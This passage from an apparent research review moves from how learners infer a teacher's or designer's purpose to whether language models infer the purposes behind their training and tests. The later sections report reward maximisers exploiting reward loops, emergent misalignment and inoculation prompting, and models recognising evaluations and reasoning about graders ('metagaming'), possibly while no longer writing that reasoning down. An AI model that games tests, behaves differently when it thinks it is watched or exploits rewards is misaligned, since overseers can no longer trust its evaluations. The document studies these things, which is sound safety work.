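The number α measures how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random from the examples that are true of the hypothesis. Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with random examples and apply the equations in turn until the results stop changing.

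Suppose a toy either just squeaks or squeaks and lights up, and a learner considers the two equally likely. An adult makes it squeak. If the adult were demonstrating one of the toy's functions at random, a squeak would be certain for the simpler toy and have a probability of 1/2 for the other, so the odds that the toy just squeaks would become 2 to 1.

Now suppose the adult is a teacher who knows that the toy does both. The learner would give "both" a probability of 1/3 after a squeak and 1 after the light. With α = 1, the teacher demonstrates the squeak with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 1/4. A learner who knows this and sees only a squeak should put the odds at 4 to 1 that the toy does nothing else. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the odds to 6 to 1, then 8 to 1, approaching certainty.

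What a teacher leaves out is also evidence. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that preschoolers explored a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher had demonstrated it. The same demonstration had no such effect when it came from someone who didn't know the toy. Exploring less saves time if the teacher has shown everything that matters, but otherwise children may miss what the teacher left out.

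Shafto's group tested the model on adults with a game about hidden rectangles. People asked to teach a rectangle's position with two points mostly placed inside points near its corners and outside points just beyond its edges. A learner needs six particular points to be certain of a rectangle, and these could take a long time to appear by chance, but a learner who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two.

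Another experiment varied the examples independently of what people believed about their source. Eighty-four people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Some sets came from people who had chosen them to teach the category, and others were random. Believing that a teacher had chosen the set made people accept a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind of set they saw.

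The order of a teacher's examples is also informative. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching text patterns by giving strings that did or didn't match. Their helpful examples came in clusters, so one example helped predict the next. A learner that treats examples as independent draws can't use this dependence.

### Ten tasks out of a hundred

Suppose there are 100 possible tasks, and a learner receives five that all belong to the same group of ten. If all 100 were equally likely, this exact sequence would have a probability of (1/100)⁵. If a designer had a reason to use only those ten and picked evenly among them, the probability would be (1/10)⁵, which is 100,000 times higher. However, a selective sample can also arise without a designer.

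This is strong evidence against a uniform draw from all 100 tasks, but not evidence for a designer. A distribution limited to the ten tasks also gives the sequence a probability of (1/10)⁵, and more tasks from the same group would never distinguish the two explanations.

The learner must also have had a reason to single out that group beforehand. One hundred tasks contain about 17 trillion different groups of ten, and any five tasks belong to many of them. A group can be described briefly by a purpose, such as "tasks that someone preparing for an arithmetic exam would need", but "arithmetic tasks" is just as brief and doesn't mention anyone's reasons.

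A designer becomes a better explanation than a fixed distribution when the choice of task depends on something, such as the learner's mistakes. Suppose five of the ten tasks are additions and five are subtractions, and the designer wants the learner to master both. Nine times out of ten, the designer picks the kind of task the learner most recently got wrong. A fixed distribution gives each kind a probability of 1/2. If 18 of the next 20 tasks are of the kind the learner most recently got wrong, the odds in favor of a designer grow by a factor of 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1,600.

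Tasks that depend on a learner's performance can't come from a fixed distribution, but a device could still produce them by following a simple rule such as "after a mistake, set another task of the same kind". Many practice programs work this way. By the argument of Ortega and colleagues, a network trained to predict its own tasks would learn this rule like any other regularity.

A change of circumstances can distinguish the designer from the rule, as with the agent and the habit in the corridor. Suppose the exam board replaces subtraction with division. A designer who is preparing the learner for the exam will switch to division, while the rule will keep setting subtraction tasks after subtraction mistakes. If the learner knows about the exam, it can predict the switch before seeing any division tasks.

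A learner needs to model the task designer when the right response to a new task depends on what the designer wanted and the earlier tasks don't make that clear. Until then, it loses nothing by modeling only the tasks. Rewards often create this need because the person who designs them usually has only some circumstances in mind.

### Rewards as messages

A standard reinforcement learner treats reward as something to maximize, regardless of who gives it or why. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give rewards that suit such a learner. Participants had to train cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. They could respond to each move with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

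The researchers looked for positive reward cycles, which are loops that bring a learner back to where it started with a net gain. Suppose the path takes four steps, and the trainer gives 1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. A dog that goes straight to the house earns 4. In a ten-step day, a dog that steps back and forth three times on the way earns 5.5. With no time limit, a dog that cares enough about future rewards would never enter the house.

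In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single moves by 24 dogs. They also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. By those judgments, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop a dog would want to repeat.

These rewards make more sense as messages about what the trainer wants. A learner that reads them this way infers the target policy π\* from each piece of feedback *f*:

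$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_t P(f_t \mid s_t, a_t, \pi^*)$$

This learner treats praise for a step forward as evidence that the step is correct, so it has no reason to go back and repeat the step for more praise.

In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs over ten simulated days. Two programs inferred the target policy and four maximized reward. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the policy consistently went into the house. The reward maximizers stayed outside collecting rewards, and their trainers did not cut those rewards more than other trainers did. Programs that could plan ahead were even harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, probably because they were better at exploiting the loops.

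In simulations, all six reward-maximizing programs learned the task from a trainer who rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong moves, but people don't seem to train this way.

The evidence that people don't design rewards for a maximizer is stronger than the evidence for any particular interpretation of their rewards. In the first experiment, 15 participants roughly followed the expected pattern of rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither account had predicted. People also reduced their rewards as a dog improved. After a dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, the one loop the researchers tested no longer gave a clear gain.

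People also seem to interpret punishments as messages. The study *Punishment* reports that people expected a punishment that made a point without leaving the recipient worse off to work as well as one that did leave the recipient worse off.

### Working back from a written reward

A programmer who writes a reward function also has a purpose, and may express it badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't penalize lava. If the robot optimizes the function as written and encounters lava, it may drive into it.

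Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence of the reward Alice had in mind. They assume that she chose a function that would produce good behavior in the environment she was designing for. A reward is a list of weights on features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. If **w̃** is the list Alice wrote and **w\*** is the one she wanted, the model is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}}, \qquad P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

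Here φ̃ lists the average features of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment. *Z* is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. β is the rationality parameter, now applied to the designer. This is inverse planning where the observed action is writing a reward.

Suppose the robot initially thinks that each lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and Alice's function is equally probable under all three values. The robot therefore still gives each value a probability of 1/3. It has learned that Alice dislikes grass and that her function provides no evidence about the value of lava.

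A robot that knows this can still cross the lava if it maximizes expected reward. If crossing one lava square saves two steps, each with a reward of −1, the shortcut is worth 2 on average, because the three possible values of lava average zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward that remains plausible. The shortcut is then worth −8, so the robot goes around.

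The tests used simulated worlds where 5% of the squares were lava, although the training map had none. Robots that inferred the designer's goal from the written reward entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors had always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally could mistake lava for the target, while the cautious robot using this method headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

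In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when Alice's function used those measurements directly. All the methods did much worse when her function scored each square by whether a classifier had labeled it dirt, grass or target.

The designers in these tests were simulated too, and the researchers leave studies of real people's mistakes to later work. The robot's caution also has a drawback, because it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The researchers suggest having it ask the designer about such cases.

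Two follow-ups extended the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as independent evidence of one true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take a more complex form than the written one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also assumes that what a designer wants is too complex to write down exactly.

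### The cost of wrongly assuming a teacher

A learner can also infer too much from what people do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that watches someone walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person just going somewhere is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a person teaching the robot would deliberately walk on the grass.

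Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and the person uses the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is just walking gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is a teacher concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person was just walking, that conclusion is far too strong.

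Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one, whatever the task. Let *D* be a person who simply does the task and *T* one who teaches. Robot *d* assumes that it is watching *D*, and robot *t* assumes that it is watching *T*. If *U* is the payoff that the person and robot share, then

$$U(D, t) \le U(D, d) \le U(T, d) \le U(T, t)$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality. Robot *d* is the best response to a person who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well as robot *t* with such a person. The proof assumes that teaching helps robot *d*, so *d* does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. Robot *t* is the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well as *d* with one. The first two steps imply that mistaking a teacher for someone who isn't teaching is at least as good as making the opposite mistake.

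They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids with safe and dangerous colors, either just to earn points or also to teach someone else. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had found in *Showing versus doing* that people move differently when they are teaching. The robots had to infer which colors were safe. As the theorem predicts, assuming a teacher when there was none did more harm than assuming none when there was one. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed a teacher did slightly worse than the one that didn't, although this difference was not statistically significant.

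One reason is that people don't all teach as the model assumes. The teaching model fit better than the simpler model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulations, this much variation lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed a teacher by about ten percentage points and barely affected the other robot. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

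A model that predicts people better would not necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observed actions, three of them an action that can come from either goal. One model makes the nine actions four times as probable as another model does. But when Bayes' rule is used to infer the goals from the actions, the better predictor gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse one. Shah and colleagues' observers had the same problem, because the one that best predicted moves inferred almost worthless rewards.

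The robot that Milli and Dragan recommend attributes a goal to the person but doesn't assume that the person chose each action to inform it. Their results therefore need not conflict with those of Ho and Cushman's group, whose reward maximizers failed because they ignored what their trainers meant. A learner that is unsure about its task designer may similarly be safer assuming that the designer has a goal than treating every detail and omission in the tasks as a hint.

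### Purposes that are not there

People often see purposes where there is no designer. Kelemen's 1999 study *Why are rocks pointy?* found that children tend to prefer purpose-based explanations of natural things. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026) cites it as evidence that children look for the purpose of clouds as well as wrenches. Newman and colleagues reported in 2010 that infants associate agents with the creation of order by 12 months.

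Associating order with agents is a sensible prior if agents produce most of the order an infant sees. It leads to mistakes when mechanisms produce order too. A designer might have chosen the ten tasks out of 100, but they might also be the ten that were easiest to collect, or the first ten in a file that didn't fully load. In those cases, a learner that assumes a teacher chose them would wrongly conclude that the other 90 don't matter.

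Sometimes an action has a purpose, but the observer doesn't know enough about the world to find it. Uchiyama gives the example of watching someone post a letter without knowing that a mail service exists. No ordinary goal explains why a person would put paper in a box and walk away. He proposes that when people can't find a goal, they may start looking for a hidden feature of the environment that would make the action worthwhile. This ability, which he calls "theory of environment", would use much of the same mental machinery as theory of mind.

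The proposal is brief and has no experiments behind it, but it suggests another use for a model of a task designer. If a task seems pointless, the learner could ask what would have to be true of the world for someone to set it. This helps only if someone had a reason to set the task, and endless hidden features of the world could explain it. Uchiyama therefore expects people to test their ideas by acting, as the observer at the mailbox could do by posting a letter and seeing whether anyone replies.

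## Do trained AI systems infer the purposes behind their training and tests?

A learner might benefit from modeling the designer of its task but never do it. Nearly all the evidence on what trained systems do comes from language models, and it concerns three different abilities: inferring a hidden fact about the source of their data, recognizing that they are in a test, and working out what the tester wants to know. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a student can tell from the silent room that this is an exam and not know what the examiner is looking for.

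### Hidden facts in scattered data

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned language models on thousands of short documents, each containing a small clue to a hidden fact. In one task, the documents gave distances and directions between known cities and a place with a label such as "City 50337". A single distance puts the place on a circle around the known city. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which one is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no single document narrowed down the location much.

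The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents for each of five hidden cities. None of the documents asked which city a label stood for. The researchers then asked the models this question, without giving distances in the prompt or letting them reason step by step, and the models named the right city 56% of the time. The models also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries, so they had linked the label to what they already knew about the city.

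GPT-3.5 essentially failed the same task when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably inferred the hidden fact during training, rather than by recalling documents when questioned.

In another task, the hidden fact was how often a coin lands heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each training document showed only individual flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for this rate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more probability to 80% than those trained on the 70% coin. This difference correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

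The method was unreliable for more complicated facts. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs could write Python definitions of most simple functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition. In the hardest version, each example came from one of two functions, and the data neither named the functions nor hinted that there were two. The models identified the pair more often than a baseline did, but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both, and current models are far stronger than either.

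A city's location and a coin's bias are facts about the process that generated the data, but neither involves a goal. Later experiments came closer to involving a goal, because the hidden fact was a pattern in the model's own new behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and others in which models trained always to choose the riskier of two options could report this tendency, for example by saying "I am risky". A model trained on code with security flaws could likewise report that its code was insecure. These reports describe the result of the training without explaining why anyone would want a risk-taking model.

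*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses another ability, learning which sources to believe. Models absorb more from sources whose claims agree with later training examples than from sources those examples contradict. If a reliable source is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50%, five confirmed claims favor reliability by (0.95/0.5)⁵, or about 25 to 1. Judging reliability this way doesn't require inferring a motive, since a source without motives, such as a broken thermometer, can also be unreliable.

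### An imagined author is not the trainer

Some fine-tuned models seem to adopt the character of whoever would typically produce their training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it generally act as if it came from the 19th century. Similarly, training on insecure code or risky financial advice can make a model misaligned in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

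A model could generalize this way by inferring what kind of author writes such text. The trainers who chose the bird names lived in the 2020s and wanted to find out how far narrow training spreads. A model that had understood their purpose would have had no reason to start acting like a Victorian. If these models infer an agent at all, it is the apparent author of the examples rather than the people who picked them.

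A different explanation for the same examples might therefore change what a model learns from them. Inoculation prompting tries this by calling for the undesired behavior in the training prompts. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that read "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model showed no emergent misalignment when tested without a system prompt or with one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

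The model had still learned the behavior, because "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree. More surprisingly, *Inoculation Prompting* reports that "You write secure code" did so too. If the model had taken the original instruction as the trainer's reason for including bad examples, a prompt about secure code should not have brought the behavior back. The result makes more sense if the model had tied the behavior to prompts that resemble its training, which was all about writing code.

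Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a mathematical account of why the method works. A simplified version is

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + r\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where *T*₀ is how strongly the model shows the trait under ordinary prompts before training, and *T*ₛ is how strongly it shows it with the added instruction. *T*\* is the level that training rewards, and *r* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

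Suppose *T*₀ is 0.02, *T*\* is 0.90 and half of any change made in training carries over to ordinary prompts. If the instruction raises the trait to 0.80, training has to add only 0.10, and the model ends up at 0.07 under ordinary prompts. If the instruction raises it only to 0.30, the model ends up at 0.32. With no added instruction, training and ordinary use share the same kind of prompt, so the model would reach 0.90. The instruction also must not raise the desired traits, or training will fail to teach those too.

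Wichers and colleagues point out that developers can measure *T*ₛ with little compute before training and use it to choose among many instructions, but finding one that works can be hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its experiments on emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to elicit the bad behavior from the untrained model, perhaps because it refuses harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rephrasings of one instruction, and the best asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

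The equation explains the results above without referring to a trainer. It assumes only that the model's behavior depends on its context. The results don't rule out that the model also represents the trainer, because an instruction to be evil gives no reason for the examples. A better test would compare two instructions that elicit insecure code equally strongly before training, one that simply asks for it and one that explains that the examples are for teaching students to spot flaws. The equation predicts the same outcome for both if *r* is also the same. If the explanation reduced the spread of bad behavior more than the simple request did, the model might be using the trainer's reason, though it might also just associate classrooms with well-behaved assistants.

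### Recognizing a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, according to its system card, a technical report that Anthropic published in 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Developers have since published how often their models recognize tests. They usually estimate this by having a second language model flag any passage in the model's written reasoning that mentions an evaluation.

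OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed the model o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. During this stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model's reasoning identified the test as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. The model never mentioned being in an alignment test during capability tests, so it was not labeling every test this way.

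OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two more sets of measurements. For the first, OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company and had a model redo the last turn of each conversation with simulated tools. The second comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which used six scenarios designed to bring out deception or sabotage.

| Model | Setting | Samples whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation |
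|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluations much more often in Apollo's scenarios, probably because invented dramas are easier to recognize as tests than replays of ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

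The rate at which a model identifies tests shows whether it can tell them from real use only when compared with the rate at which it mistakes real conversations for tests. A model that called every conversation a test would identify 100% of tests. If a model mentions an evaluation in 41% of tests and 1% of real conversations, a mention is 41 times as likely in a test as in a real conversation. If it does so in 20% of real conversations, a mention is only about twice as likely in a test.

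False alarms appear to be rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked more broadly for any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task, and confirmed it in roughly 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in one sample. But most people's requests look nothing like Apollo's scenarios, so the gap between test results and real use is partly due to how unusual the tests are.

The simulated coding work allows a closer comparison because it copies real tasks. The evaluation-awareness rate was 0.76% in the original conversations and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra in the simulation, but the comparison is imperfect because several different models produced the original conversations. OpenAI puts more weight on another result: when GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would have been chosen 50% of the time, so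 the replays contained a few clues that they were simulated.

Models also make the opposite mistake of taking a real environment for a simulated one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. But it also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

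All the published rates count only the recognition that a model writes down. In one of o3's test scenarios, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% late in the capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about grading and oversight or had only stopped writing about them.

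### Knowing what the tester wants

A model can recognize that it is being tested but misunderstand what the test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a test of whether a model will refuse dangerous instructions. The model might correctly identify this as an alignment test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction. They use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

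Two models formed different ideas about the designer of one of OpenAI's security tests. The test gives an agent a very hard but authorized task and places a vulnerable system nearby that the agent has no permission to touch, to see whether the agent stays within bounds. When GPT-6 Astra reasoned about the test, it largely considered whether someone had made the task impossible on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol also considered how the vulnerable system had been set up as a trap, which is much closer to the real purpose. OpenAI instructs the language model that grades these samples not to count knowing about the evaluation or a grader as knowing about the trap.

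Another experiment shows that this kind of reasoning depends on more than being told that a task is a test. Both versions of the prompt said that the model was being evaluated. One added that a score above a certain threshold would block the model's deployment, the other that a score below it would. Over o3's capabilities training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version. If the model had only been learning to detect tests, both versions should have had much the same effect. However, the prompt stated the consequences of each score, so the model did not have to infer the tester's aims from the tasks.

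To measure how well a model understands graders, researchers need questions with known answers, not just a count of how often it mentions them. They could ask the model what a test measures, offer several plausible purposes, and compare its choice with the designer's intended purpose. Giving people the same material would show how much of that purpose any careful reader could infer.

### Reading about tests and learning from tasks

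Language models' training data includes a lot of text about AI training, such as papers on safety tests and descriptions of benchmarks, so models may recognize a kind of test they have only seen described. Training text about AI systems can also affect how a model acts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes an experiment by Berglund and others in which a model was fine-tuned on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When later prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

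Some of what models write about tests must come from text in their training data, such as the name of the safety group Redwood Research, which no coding task would teach them. METR, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organization, such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found "Redwood" even more often than "OpenAI" in the reasoning they studied, where it seemed to refer to almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation.

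o3's metagaming also increased during capabilities training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to oversight or grading outside the scenario. The model also searched its environment for a supposed grader more often. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in at least one scenario the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

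These changes show that reward can make reasoning about graders more frequent, but not that a system could arrive at the idea of a grader from tasks alone. o3 had read about graders before this training began, so practice may have taught it only that the idea was worth using.

Removing all text about AI training from a model's training data might not keep the model from learning about AI testing. Treutlein and colleagues asked whether deleting a dangerous fact from the training data is enough to keep a model from learning it, and their models reconstructed facts that no document stated. A model might likewise piece together the idea of AI testing from scattered hints about exams, software and experiments.

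A system trained without human text avoids this problem. The coin-predicting networks of Ortega and colleagues learned from sequences alone and still tracked what the tosses revealed about the coin. So inferring a hidden fact about the source of data doesn't require human text. But the results on recognizing tests and their purposes all come from language models, so we don't know whether a network trained only on games or gridworlds could recognize them too.

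### An experiment with a purposeful designer

An experiment could look for this directly in a gridworld with no text. In each episode, the learner sees a map of a final maze it will have to cross. Before crossing it, the learner gets several practice mazes, each with one of four hazards: ice, water, sand or wind. A designer who wants the learner to get through the final maze picks practice mazes with the hazards it will meet there. The learner has to predict the hazard in the next practice maze.

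A second learner gets the same practice mazes in the same order, but with the final maps shuffled between episodes. Shuffling keeps the distribution of tasks the same but removes the purpose that connects the practice to the map. If both learners then see maps with new combinations of hazards, only the first has reason to expect practice that matches the map.

Passing this test would not show that the first learner models a designer, because it could be following a simple rule such as "practice whatever is on the map". The final maps used in training should therefore place every hazard on the only route to the exit, so that a learner would practice the same things whether it followed the rule or modeled the designer. The researchers then show the learner a map with ice and water where a wall seals off the water. A designer would see no point in practicing water, but a learner following the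 rule would be equally likely to practice either hazard.

The table shows how surprising each kind of practice maze should be to learners with different models, measured as negative log probability. The values for a learner with a model of the designer use assumed probabilities of 0.95 for ice and 0.05 for water.

| What the learner models | Surprise at ice | Surprise at water |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed distribution over four hazards | 1.39 | 1.39 |
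| A rule that copies the map | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A designer preparing it for the final maze | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The same logic underlies the infant studies in which an agent no longer has anything to jump over. The walled-off water looks much as it did before but no longer matters to the goal.

A critic could reply that the learner has a slightly better rule, "practice whatever is on the route". The researchers could test this by giving the learner boots that make ice harmless, or by moving the exit so that the route avoids the ice. If the learner's predictions still follow the designer's goal, the critic has to add another clause to the rule for each change, much as the device in the corridor needed a new habit for every layout.

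A learner that failed might have had too little variety in its training. ToMnet learned about agents by watching many of them, and this learner could similarly train with many designers. Some would prepare it for the final maze, while others would test it by always setting the hazard it handles worst. After a few practice mazes, the learner should be able to tell which kind of designer it has. The researchers could check its answer because they would know each designer's purpose.

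The same experiment would work with a language model given written descriptions of the mazes. If the language model predicted the designer's choices but the gridworld learner did not, even after training with many designers, the language model probably learned the idea of a designer from its training text.
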